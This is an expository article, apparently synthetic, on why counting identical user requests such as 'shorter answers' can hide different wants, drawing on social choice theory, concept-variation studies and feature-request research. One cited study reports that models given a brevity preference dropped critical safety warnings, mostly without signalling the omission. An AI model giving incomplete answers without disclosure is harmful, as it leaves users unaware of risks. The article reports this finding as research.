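# Aggregating user requests when the same words hide different wants

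## How one request can stand for several wants

Companies, governments and researchers regularly have to turn many people's requests into a single decision. For example, a software firm ranks feature requests by votes, and a ministry tallies support for proposals. Aggregation is any rule that turns many people's statements, votes or choices into one result, and counting is its simplest form. Counting works on statements, which are the words a person writes, endorses or votes for. A want is the outcome the person hopes those words will bring about. Surface agreement is many people endorsing the same statement, and it can be high even when those people want quite different things.

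The problem also arises in building language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to reply to users. Some developers write a constitution, a set of principles, and train the model to follow it. Many also gather a preference dataset, which records human judgments of which of several model answers is best. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses one such dataset, PRISM, in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt and a participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. A reward model learns from a preference dataset to score new answers, combining many people's judgments into one scale.

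In an invented example, the developer of an AI assistant receives requests for "shorter answers" from 100 users. Forty want the warnings dropped, 35 want only the conclusion, and 25 want everything the answer now contains, in fewer words. For each user, a change scores +1 if it helps, 0 if it makes no difference and −1 if it does harm.

| Change | 40 who want warnings dropped | 35 who want only the conclusion | 25 who want the same content in fewer words | Total |
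|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the warnings | +40 | 0 | −25 | 15 |
| Give only the conclusion | 0 | +35 | −25 | 10 |
| Tighten the wording | 0 | 0 | +25 | 25 |
| Let each user choose | +40 | +35 | +25 | 100 |

The zeros are a simplification. A user who wants only the conclusion still has to search for it after the warnings are removed. A conclusion-only answer spares a user who is tired of warnings from reading them, but it also removes the reasoning, and the example treats that gain and loss as equal.

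Suppose 45 other users ask for a button that exports a conversation, and all 45 mean the same thing by it. Building the button scores 45. A ranking by raw count puts it a distant second, but the best single change to the answers scores only 25, and cutting the warnings, the largest group's choice, scores 15. Only the setting beats the export button, with a score of 100, which agrees with the ranking by raw count. But the example ignores that a real setting takes time to build, helps only the users who find it, and leaves the developer to pick a default.

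The ambiguity matters in this table because each group's best single change is in a different row, so the developer can't choose well without knowing who wants what. If the first two groups were also content with tighter wording, that row would score 100. The users would still have different ideals of a short answer, but the developer wouldn't need to know about them to choose well.

The −1 for losing a safety warning is also a choice. If the loss counts as −2 instead, the score for cutting the warnings drops from 15 to −10. The heavier weight is plausible. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, with and without a saved note that the user prefers short, simple answers. The note raised the share of answers missing a critical item (something that would change the decision or protect the user) from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4%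 to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Depending on the model, 78–96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers could still include critical items. When asked where to set up a generator, the same Gemini model once kept the warning about distance in a 23-word answer.

A request for "shorter" answers is still informative. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. The requests matched the ratings in direction, but a request for "shorter" doesn't specify what to cut.

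### Four ways wants differ

People who endorse the same statement can disagree about what a word in it means, how far the change it calls for should go, what purpose that change serves, and what it will do.

The most familiar case is a request containing a word with several meanings. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a paper on how language models handle ambiguous requests, gives the example of a request that depends on "seniority", which could mean age, role in the organisation or joining date. Each reading gives a different result.

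People who agree on what a request means may still disagree about how far it should go. If seniority means age, someone still has to set the age. In politics, most of the disagreement can be about extent. *Mass support for proposals to reshape policing depends on the implications* (Vaughn, Peyton and Huber, 2022) found strong public support for reforming the police and opposition to defunding or abolishing them, with people opposing the policies as well as the slogans. According to Yale University's summary of the study, *Resistance to "defund" or "abolish" the police rooted in policy proposals* (2022), the public accepted social services as a supplement to the police but not as a replacement. A petition for "a bigger role for social services" could collect signatures both from people who want to supplement the police and from people who want to replace them.

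People can make the same concrete request for different reasons. In August 2025 OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it after protests, and retired it there in February 2026. Users campaigned under the tag #keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with that tag, 22,879 of which gave an explicit reason. The most common reason was trust or a continuing relationship with the model (37% of those posts), followed by its style and the quality of its responses (31%), users' rights (29%), the lack of an equivalent replacement (28%) and wider public values (25%). Personalised support and a shared working history accounted for 11%. A post could give two reasons, so the shares overlap.

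The demands varied too. Of the posts that made an explicit demand, 42% asked OpenAI to restore or maintain access, and 46% asked it to explain itself or take responsibility for its decisions. Other demands included notice periods, control over switching between models, and a preserved copy for users to run themselves. OpenAI could have met several of these demands without keeping GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and keeping it would not have been enough to meet several others.

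Those shares are rough. A language model sorted the posts, and its categories have had only a preliminary check on 200 of them. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, so these are shares of posts, not people. However, a smaller study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found a similar pattern. About 13% of its 1,482 posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work, about 27% described attachment to it, and only 6.3% described both.

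Finally, two people can agree on meaning, extent and purpose and still expect different results. Vaughn and colleagues trace support for changes to policing to what those changes imply for crime and safety. They found that beliefs about a movement's racial makeup or its association with violent protest did not explain the differences in support. Two people may both want safe streets, but one may expect a cut in police numbers to make the streets safer while the other expects it to make them less safe.

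The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Some of the 40 users who want warnings dropped may think the warnings are boilerplate, and one example involving carbon monoxide might change their minds. Such an example won't help a user who has read the warnings and believes them but is tired of them.

### How much word meanings vary

Psychologists have measured word meaning more directly than the other three differences, and for words much plainer than "seniority". In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them about common animals and the other half about American politicians. Each person got one target and 36 pairs drawn from the other nine names in the set, and picked the member of each pair that was more like the target. For example, they might choose whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to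 a penguin. Each question was asked twice, and people repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time.

Disagreement alone doesn't reveal how many concepts are in play, so the researchers grouped people whose answers resembled each other. Their method, known as a Chinese restaurant process, does not fix the number of groups in advance. It starts with a preference for few groups and abandons it only as far as the answers require. If n people fall into k groups of sizes x₁, …, x_k, the starting probability of that arrangement is

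(x₁ − 1)! × … × (x_k − 1)! / n!

For four people, the prior probability is 6/24 that they all belong to one group and 1/24 that each belongs to a separate group. Differing answers can then shift the probability toward separate groups, because members of the same group should answer alike, after allowing for the 12% of cases in which people contradicted themselves.

The researchers estimated the number of groups in the population from their sample, using a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In its basic form, the formula adds roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of groups observed, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. Having many single-member groups in the sample implies that many more groups remain unseen.

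With about 100 people per word, the clustering found 5 to 13 groups for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians. A second experiment used features instead of similarity. In it, 1,000 people each answered 105 yes-or-no questions about two of the animals or politicians, such as whether a finch is smart. This gave similar counts, with 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery but split over whether they are graceful. Overall, the researchers estimate that at least 10 to 30 variants of a concept exist in the population, even for common nouns.

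Besides the long tail of rare variants, people also differ in which common variant of a concept they hold. The chance that two random people share a concept was about 14–70% for animals and 13–33% for politicians. Senior author Celeste Kidd put it at around 12% for "penguin" in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*.

Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer they did. Their guesses were about two-thirds for almost any true level of agreement below 80%, even for answers that practically nobody else gave.

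An earlier experiment was closer to policy than the one on animals. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, asked 104 people to classify short descriptions under political words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparent", or under everyday words. One item asked whether releasing your taxes behind a paywall is transparent or secretive. They found about five variants per word, and people again overestimated how many others would agree with them. The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases to roughly estimate the maximum variation, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary uses of the words.

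People can also differ over how well a word fits clear cases, not just borderline ones. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) had one group of people adjust cartoon faces until they looked clearly happy, clearly sad or ambiguous, and another group rate them. Raters disagreed most about whether a face was positive or negative when it was ambiguous, but their ratings of how well the word "happy" fitted varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones.

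Broad words may vary more in meaning from person to person than narrow ones. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts and measured how similar the definitions were on a scale from 0 to 1. Definitions of "plant" scored 0.787 and those of "rose" 0.846, while "game" scored 0.789 and "chess" 0.822. In each of three families of concepts, the broadest concept had the least similar definitions. The differences are small, and the study tested only one word at each level of breadth in each family. Still, the results fit the suspicion that a request for "better answers" stands for a wider range of wants than a request for "fewer bullet points".

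### From word meanings to requests

None of the people in these experiments was asking for anything. The clustering detects any reliable difference in how people compare a penguin with a whale, even one that wouldn't change what they want done, and it can't identify what the difference consists of. People with thirty different concepts of a penguin could all read a sign that forbids feeding penguins the same way. So it would be a mistake to apply the 12%, or the 10 to 30 variants, to a list of feature requests. The experiments also leave out extent, purpose and expected effects, and people who define every word identically could still differ on these.

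Survey research gives a better idea of how often a difference in meaning changes an answer. *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (Conrad and Schober, 2005) describes a study in which 125 people answered official questions about smoking, reported what they took the terms to mean, and then answered again with definitions provided. Over 59% of the time, a respondent's understanding differed from the survey designers' on at least one feature. The answer proved unreliable in only 45% of those cases. In the rest, the difference didn't matter to the respondent's circumstances. For example, a person who has not moved house can misunderstand "moving expenses" and still correctly report having none.

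When a difference in interpretation affects the outcome, the effect can be large. One survey question asked whether people had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, report that 23% of respondents counted only cigarettes they had finished, while 54% counted cigarettes they had taken only one puff from. According to Conrad and Schober, these different interpretations put 10% of respondents in the wrong branch of the survey, as smokers or non-smokers.

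Duan and Lupyan also tested whether differences in meaning hinder communication. One person gave three one-word clues to a hidden word and another tried to guess it. Pairs who organised word meanings in similar ways did better, but the effect was modest. The players also couldn't ask each other what a clue meant, as they could in ordinary conversation. A vote on a feature request usually doesn't allow such questions either.

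For requests, the overconfidence may matter more than the number of variants. A user who assumes that most people mean the same thing by "shorter" has little reason to explain what they mean. Conrad and Schober found something similar in a web survey where people could click on a term for its definition. Respondents who were told only that definitions were available clicked in 23% of the cases where the definition would have settled a doubtful answer. Those who were told to check definitions to be sure they had understood clicked in 83% of such cases.

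## When people agree for opposite reasons

People who mean the same thing by a request may still want it for different reasons. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether that should matter. Their debate is about the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers option y to option x, society should prefer y too. A stronger version adds that society should prefer y if at least one person does and nobody prefers x, and that if everyone is indifferent between the two, society should be as well. The principle looks hard to reject because it applies only when nobody objects, so it never requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

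The main example in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015; written in 1997) is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for it once the people of the poor country agree. One group expects a large influx of goods, people and techniques that will end the old way of life, and welcomes this because it thinks that way of life is backward. The other group treasures the old way of life and expects only a little extra traffic and convenience. Both groups want the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a case for funding it.

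Mongin argues that anyone deciding for society needs a reason to rank the bridge above no bridge, and a bare preference isn't one. A person's taste for books, for instance, isn't by itself an argument for giving libraries more money. The reason has to come from people's reasons for their preferences, but here those are opposed, and the Pareto principle includes no rule for choosing between them. Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The bridge may still be a good idea, but an organisation that builds it has to side with one group's reasons.

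Mongin insists that nobody in the example needs to be irrational. He assumes that the people are reflective, can state and defend their reasons, and follow the standard theory of rational choice. The problem comes from how the reasons are distributed among them.

He defines any agreement without shared reasons as spurious, but his argument only works if the reasons conflict. If one villager wants the bridge for getting to a hospital and another wants it for selling vegetables, the organisation can accept both reasons. Most of the reasons users gave for keeping GPT-4o were similarly compatible.

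### How two disagreements cancel

Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* uses a numerical example, adapted from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, to show how opposite reasons can produce the same preference. Alice and Bob must choose between x and y without knowing which of two states of the world, s₁ or s₂, will occur. Each assigns a probability to each state and a utility (a number for how good the result would be) to each option in each state. An option's score is the sum of its utilities in the two states, each multiplied by the probability of that state.

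| | Probability of s₁, s₂ | Utility of x in s₁, s₂ | Utility of y in s₁, s₂ | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.2, 0.8 | 10, 3 | 1, 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 0.7, 0.3 | 2, 9 | 9, 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Average of the two | 0.45, 0.55 | 6, 6 | 5, 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

For Alice, x scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 and y scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.0. For Bob, x scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 and y scores 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9. Both prefer y. But someone who averages their probabilities and utilities gets 0.45 × 6 + 0.55 × 6 = 6.0 for x and 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 4 = 4.45 for y, and so picks x, the option neither prefers.

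The reason is clearer from what each person gains or loses by having y instead of x. Alice loses 9 in s₁ and gains 3 in s₂. Bob gains 7 in s₁ and loses 7 in s₂. So they disagree about which state makes y the better option and about which state is more likely, and each thinks the state where y is better for them is the more likely one. Alice's expected gain is 0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × 3 = 0.6, and Bob's is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × (−7) = 2.8. Their disagreements about utilities and probabilities cancel out, so both prefer y.

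With the utilities averaged, y is worse than x by 1 in s₁ and by 2 in s₂, so it is worse whatever the probabilities are. Alice and Bob couldn't both prefer y if they held the same beliefs. Alice prefers y only if the probability of s₁ is below 0.25, and Bob only if it is above 0.5. If either persuaded the other, they would disagree about what to do. If they both adopted the midpoint of their probabilities, 0.45, both would switch to x.

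The averages assume that a point of Alice's utility is worth the same as a point of Bob's. Counting Bob's utilities four times as heavily as Alice's and adopting his probabilities would put y ahead, but that comes close to letting Bob decide. The problem gets worse when the rule has to work for every pair of options. As *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts, economists showed decades ago that if people's beliefs differ and society must itself maximise expected utility, obeying the Pareto principle leads to dictatorship. One person's probabilities or utilities become society's, whatever anyone else thinks. The paper proves that the problem persists even if society's preferences can take a more flexible form.

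Mongin shows that if two people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many pairs of options on which they agree for opposite reasons, which is called spurious unanimity. This result is about options one could construct, so we can't tell from it how often people actually vote on such options.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) gives a more everyday case. Some members of a group support an amendment, others oppose it, and each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view. When someone proposes a two-thirds rule for deciding the matter, both sides back it because both expect to win, and at least one side is wrong. Such mistakes are plausible, since Marti, Wu and colleagues found that people overestimated how many others shared their answers.

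### The case for accepting the agreement

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known argument for accepting agreements like these. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. He regards this as a source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show each other respect. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggests that such agreements also play a large role outside the law, including in democratic discussion.

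A case that Metschl takes from the philosopher Isaac Levi supports this view. A Catholic and a communist have very different aims, but they agree that a national health insurance plan that prohibits abortion is better than no plan. If the government refused to act until they agreed on their reasons, it might never act, and both would get the outcome they consider worse. In a diverse society, requiring shared reasons could block much of what people agree on.

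Unlike Alice and Bob, the Catholic and the communist can agree on what the plan will do, so neither has to be mistaken, and both can still be content once it takes effect. Either Alice or Bob will wish they had chosen x as soon as the true state is known.

Mongin's objection also applies when there is no uncertainty. In another version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Some people want only the first effect and some want only the second, but both groups would rather have both effects than neither. Mongin still thinks that their agreement doesn't bind anyone deciding for society, who has to judge independently whether the effects are good on balance. That requirement is fair for someone deciding whether the bridge is good, but it is less convincing for someone whose job is to give people what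 they ask for, since everyone knows what they are getting and prefers it to the alternative.

In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) argues that the answer depends on whose interests are at stake. He imagines two people who would split the profits from an investment. It pays back ten times the outlay if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. One investor gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Both conclude that the chance of success is 9% and decline. But averaging their estimates gives 50% for each event, which makes the chance of success 25% and the investment worth making.

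Nehring argues that they should decline if the money is their own. He calls this a case of shared self-interest and offers two defences of following the unanimous choice. One is that reasonable people can hold different beliefs, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either has made an error. The other is that people have a right to make mistakes about their own affairs, so overruling them would be paternalistic.

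Nehring then supposes that the two are trustees investing on behalf of a child. Because they share this responsibility, their preferences and judgements matter only as information about what would be best for the child. He argues that if all their evidence concerns the two separate events, the group can rightly act on the 25% estimate and invest, even though each trustee would decline.

Courts are an example of shared responsibility. Suppose a defendant owes damages only if there was a duty of care, there was negligence, and the negligence caused the harm. Three judges each reject a different one of these points and accept the other two. All three would deny damages, yet each point has a two-to-one majority, so a panel that votes point by point would award them. Mongin (2008) compares a general impossibility result about combining logical judgements to spurious unanimity, and attributes the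 impossibility to the requirement to preserve unanimous verdicts.

Nehring acknowledges an odd consequence of the trustee case, which is that a single trustee with either set of beliefs should decline the investment, but the two together should make it. The conflict depends partly on the averaging rule. Taking the geometric mean (here, the square root of the product of the two estimates) gives each event a probability of 30% and the investment a 9% chance of success, which is what both trustees think. Nehring proves that for sufficiently complex decisions, no rule that treats everyone equally and combines their views on each question separately can always avoid such conflicts.

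Nehring's distinction supports giving Alice and Bob y if the choice affects only them, even though one of them will regret it. If they are choosing for somebody else, their agreement is much weaker evidence. Many requests to companies and governments fall in between. For example, people who vote on how an AI assistant should behave may be thinking of both their own use and its effects on others. Nehring leaves open how to handle such mixed cases.

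### What a decision-maker needs to know

Some theorists have tried to keep the Pareto principle only for agreements that deserve it. Metschl describes a proposal by the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler to apply the principle only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to the options' outcomes. Their example of the problem is two gentlemen who agree to a duel, each 90% sure he will win. Levi's test is whether each person would keep their preference after adopting anyone else's probabilities. Alice and Bob fail it, because with Bob's probabilities Alice would score x at 7.9 and y at 2.5, and with Alice's probabilities Bob would score x at 7.6 and y at 3.4.

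Both proposals require information that a vote between x and y doesn't provide. A decision-maker could ask people for their reasons, and researchers studying deliberative forums have measured whether people who agree share them. *Spurious unanimity revisited* (2026) argues that preferences alone may be enough, provided the decision-maker looks at more than one pair of options. The argument goes against a classical condition in social choice theory, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which society's ranking of two options can depend only on how people rank those two.

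Further choices could reveal how Alice and Bob differ without asking either for a reason. Suppose each can choose whether a small prize pays out in s₁ or s₂. Alice will pick s₂ and Bob will pick s₁, which shows that they disagree about what is likely. Asking them to rank the four possible outcomes as if each were certain would show that they also disagree about what is good. With enough such choices, one could work out each person's probabilities and utilities, which are the only reasons in the standard theory.

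We still couldn't tell from choices alone whether a point of Alice's utility is worth a point of Bob's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that ranking social options may require comparing people's welfare, or knowing what they are able to do and be.

People with the same beliefs can also refuse to make the same judgment for opposite reasons. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians comparing a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state the reform is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second, and in the other state the values are swapped. Both think the probability of the first state could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the first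 would expect to gain 10 from the reform if the probability were 0.8, and the second would expect the same gain if it were 0.2.

The reform leaves the two politicians 40 points worse off between them in either state, even though both refuse to call the status quo at least as good. Each has relied on the opposite end of the same range, so their shared refusal gives society less reason to refuse too than it seems to. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if society always respects shared refusals like this one, it can give weight to several people's tastes only when those people all hold the same single set of probabilities. They propose respecting a shared refusal only when people agree on how to rank the outcomes involved. So if many people in a survey decline to endorse current policy, they don't necessarily share support for changing it.

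### The same outcome or the same words

In all these examples, people agree on an outcome or option that is the same for everyone. The two groups in the poor country disagree about what the bridge will do, but they would get the same bridge. The users who ask for "shorter answers" haven't agreed on anything that specific, and some of them would be worse off if the developer cut the warnings.

The Pareto principle therefore doesn't support cutting the warnings. Mongin makes a similar point about elections. Voters could elect a candidate unanimously even though some prefer a rival and are voting strategically. The result may be democratically legitimate, but the Pareto principle doesn't apply, because the voters' preferences weren't unanimous.

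Some of Mongin's argument also applies when people use the same words for different wants. A count of endorsements isn't enough to justify a particular change, even if everyone counted is rational and uses "shorter" in a sensible way. Their different wants don't justify doing the opposite either, since keeping every answer long would please none of them. Looking at further choices also helps, because users who all endorse "shorter answers" will pick differently if the developer shows them an answer without warnings next to one with only the conclusion. The calculations about averaging and dictatorship don't transfer directly, because they assume that everyone is ranking the same options.

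The defences of agreement apply less well to user requests that share only their wording. Nehring's case for respecting shared self-interest and Sunstein's case for settling on a particular result both depend on people preferring the same outcome. But Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also defends agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", which he considers crucial to making constitutions. People can accept such a phrase while disagreeing about much of what it requires, as long as someone can work out the particulars later. A developer who wants to change the length of answers has to work out the particulars before making the change.

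## Software feature requests

Open-source projects usually publish their users' requests along with their code, so outsiders can check how developers count them. Companies do similar work in private. Pagano and Bruegge, in *User Involvement in Software Evolution Practice* (2013), interviewed one person at each of five software companies. The companies received feedback by email, through app stores and through forms inside the software. Developers pooled it, split up messages that made several suggestions, separated error reports from feature requests, judged each request's importance and estimated how many users had made it.

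A program can often match error reports because a crash leaves a technical trace, but a person has to read and compare feature requests. One product manager said that users might ask for different things with the same goal in mind, so the job was to work out why they were asking. It is harder to notice when users ask for the same thing with different goals in mind. At another company, some users kept asking for advanced features while others valued simplicity, and the company ignored such contradictory feedback until a clear opinion emerged. That approach only works if the disagreement shows in what users write.

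Four of the five interviewees would rather show users the existing requests and let them vote, which saves developers most of the reading. The product manager disagreed, fearing that other people's requests would restrict users' creativity. Voting also loses information, because a user who would have written "drop the warnings" may vote for "shorter answers" instead, and the developer never learns that the user wanted the warnings removed. GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026) announced a feature with a similar effect, which suggests up to three existing requests that might match the one a user is writing.

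Some projects turn votes into decisions automatically. Microsoft's *Automated Issue Triaging* describes a bot that promotes a feature request for the code editor VS Code to the project's backlog if it gets 20 upvotes within 60 days. If 12 voters want one thing and 8 want another, the request is still promoted, although neither group has enough votes to promote it alone.

### Merging duplicates by hand

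*An Analysis of Requirements Evolution in Open Source Projects* (Heck and Zaidman, 2013) counted the feature requests that people had marked as duplicates in 14 projects. The share ranged from 2% to 36% and was highest in Firefox (2,920 of 8,023 requests). Marking a duplicate closes the request and refers readers to the original discussion. This is useful because a team that misses a duplicate may build the same feature twice, according to *A Quality Framework for Agile Requirements* (2014).

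To find out why people submit duplicate requests, Heck read 177 of them from six projects, including all 27 from Apache's web server and 30 recent ones from each of the others. Most repeated an earlier request, and a simple search would have found the original in 55 cases. But 17 were new requests with the same solution as an earlier one, nine matched an earlier one only in part, and two weren't duplicates at all. Together these are 16% of the sample. Another 28 described the same problem as an earlier request in different words.

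Merging two requests does little harm to a count if one change would satisfy both, because both authors support that change, even if for different reasons. Merging requests that only partly match does more harm. One user asked for a few changes to the way Apache's server hosts large numbers of websites. A developer rejected most of them, noted that somebody had already reported the part about stripping "www" from addresses, and marked the whole request as a duplicate of that report. Anyone who counts duplicates as votes would credit the report with a supporter who had also asked for other changes.

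The tracking software contributes to the problem. Most of the projects used Bugzilla, which let people link two requests only by marking one as blocking or duplicating the other. People therefore used the duplicate link for looser connections. In the NetBeans project, somebody merged two requests while admitting that they were "not exactly the same idea", because both addressed the same problem and it made sense to keep them together.

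The 16% is rough because Heck inferred what people wanted from their requests and the comments underneath, without contacting them, and because the sample leaves out duplicates that nobody had marked. Still, no study seems to have come closer to comparing merged requests with what the requesters wanted. Niu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies in *Feature Request Analysis and Processing* and concluded that researchers have barely explored how to check a developer's interpretation of requests against the users' intent.

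### Grouping requests by their words

Large forums receive too many requests for anyone to sort by hand. *Automated Support For Managing Feature Requests in Open Forums*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes a system that sorts them into discussion threads. The system first removes common words such as "this" and "because" and reduces the others to their roots, so "answers" becomes "answer". It then weights each word by the number of times it occurs in the request, multiplied by log₂(N/n), where N is the number of requests in the forum and n is the number that contain the word. This gives rare words the most weight and gives no weight to a word that appears in every request.

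Each request is now a list of weights, or a vector. The similarity of two vectors a and b is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_w b_w) / (|a| × |b|)

where w is the number of different words in the forum and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared weights. The similarity is 1 if two requests contain the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common.

To create the threads, the system estimates how many topics the forum contains and chooses that many starting points, as unlike each other as possible. It assigns each request to the nearest starting point, then moves each starting point to the centre of its thread. It then shifts requests between threads as long as this makes the threads more coherent. Later requests join the nearest thread. When the estimated number of topics rises, the system splits its least coherent thread in two.

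Suppose a forum for an AI assistant holds 1,024 requests, including these four. "Answer" appears in 256 requests, so its weight is log₂(1,024/256) = 2. "Short" and "drop" each appear in 64 requests and have a weight of 4, while "safety" and "warn" each appear in 32 and have a weight of 5.

| Request | What the author wants | Words left, with weights |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Please make answers shorter" | No warnings | answer 2, short 4 |
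| B: "Make the answers shorter" | Only the conclusion | answer 2, short 4 |
| C: "Drop the safety warnings" | No warnings | drop 4, safety 5, warn 5 |
| D: "Shorter answers without warnings" | No warnings | answer 2, short 4, warn 5 |

The users who wrote A and B want different things, but the two requests have a similarity of 1. Their vectors are identical, so each thread's centre is equally close to both, and they will normally end up in the same thread. A and C have a similarity of 0, even though their users want the same thing. They could still share a thread if requests like D combine their words, but A's own wording does not connect it to C.

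D's author states the want explicitly, but this barely helps. D's similarity to B, whose author wants something else, is 20/(√45 × √20) = 0.67, while its similarity to C is only 25/(√45 × √66) = 0.46. If "without" and "with" are both on the list of common words, D also becomes identical to a request for "shorter answers with warnings".

The researchers tested the system on 1,000 requests from the forum of SugarCRM, a program for managing customer relationships. They compared its threads with a grouping they had made by tidying up the users' own threads. Agreement was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rose to 0.62 when they simulated user corrections to 1,000 pairs of requests. On four topics they examined closely, the system did at least as well as the users. For example, users had scattered 11 requests about language support over seven threads, and the system put nine of them in a single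 thread.

That makes it easier to find the right discussion. But a thread about language support could include requests for many languages, and a developer couldn't tell from its size how many people want any one of them. User corrections could separate A from B, but only if somebody already knows that the people who wrote them want different things.

### What language models change

Newer methods can compare meanings as well as words. Niu and colleagues describe one that uses the language model BERT to match users' informal phrases to the official terms for a product's attributes. Such a method could rate "drop the safety warnings" and "skip the disclaimers" as similar in meaning, although they share no important words. It would also be less likely to ignore the "without" in D.

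However, it can't separate A from B, because nothing in their texts distinguishes them. Even a better model would need other information, such as the users' earlier messages or their answers to a question. Some programs in the survey label the sentences in a request as explanations, benefits, drawbacks or examples, which helps a developer find the reason for the request if the author gave one.

Niu and colleagues found that research on feature requests had yet to make full use of large language models and lacked standard tests for them. A later evaluation, *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026), had several models classify user feedback by type of request. It measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The models averaged 0.59 with no examples and 0.68 with a few. Llama 3 scored highest, at 0.74. It is well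 behind current models, so these figures probably understate what is possible now. However, the type of a request is much easier to identify than the want behind it.

Language models can also write the questions that a developer might put to a user. K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Feature Requests*, gave GPT-4o descriptions of 167 defects in feature requests, such as an ambiguous phrase or a missing detail. Two of the researchers judged that it wrote a suitable question for 164 of them. It was much worse at deciding when to ask. Without examples to learn from, it labelled all 70 requests in one test incomplete, while human annotators had labelled only 40 that way. The researchers thought most of its extra findings were reasonable, but a tool that flags every request doesn't help a developer choose which ones to ask about. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found the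 opposite problem in other models, which recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

### What developers ask

*Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd* (2025), by the same team, studied what developers do with unclear requests. The team collected 476 feature requests, 414 for the messaging app Signal and 62 for the social network Mastodon, and picked 50 at random. Two annotators checked these for ambiguity, meaning text with at least two plausible readings, and for missing information. They found problems in 34 requests, of which 12 were only ambiguous, 12 were only incomplete and 10 were both.

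Developers sought no clarification in 39 of the 50 cases. Of the 50 requests, 34 had a defect, and developers left at least 23 of those unquestioned, since at most 16 of the 39 were clear. When developers did ask, they mostly asked about the user's goal or whether the idea was feasible. They rarely asked about the wording, and hardly anyone discussed where a new feature would appear on the screen.

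One user asked for a way to delete contact keys, the codes the app stores to encrypt messages to each contact. The user disliked scrolling through the old keys of friends who had changed their numbers or uninstalled the app. The proposed solution began, "Let us long press them for deleting". The annotators noted that "them" could mean the friends or the keys, and suggested asking which. The answer would affect where developers put the new control.

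However, the want is fairly clear on either reading, because the user asks to delete keys in both the title and the first sentence. A developer could pick a sensible place for the control and satisfy this user. The annotation also doesn't show why anyone else would support the request. Another user might want to delete a key after losing trust in a friend's phone, and resolving "them" wouldn't reveal that.

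The study measures ambiguity within single requests. It doesn't compare what different requesters or supporters want, and this is the main limit on what we can learn from it about counting requests.

The sample is also small and covers only two projects. The annotators' agreement was moderate, at 0.61 for ambiguity and 0.64 for incompleteness on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so another pair of annotators might have arrived at a figure other than 34.

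### Why developers often don't ask

*Demystifying Feature Requests* includes interviews with seven contributors to Signal's Android app, who all said they first respond to an unclear request by asking questions, such as why the user wants the feature and what problem it would solve. That is hard to reconcile with the 39 requests where nobody asked. The researchers tried to recruit from 510 contributors, so the seven who took part may be unusually interested in the subject.

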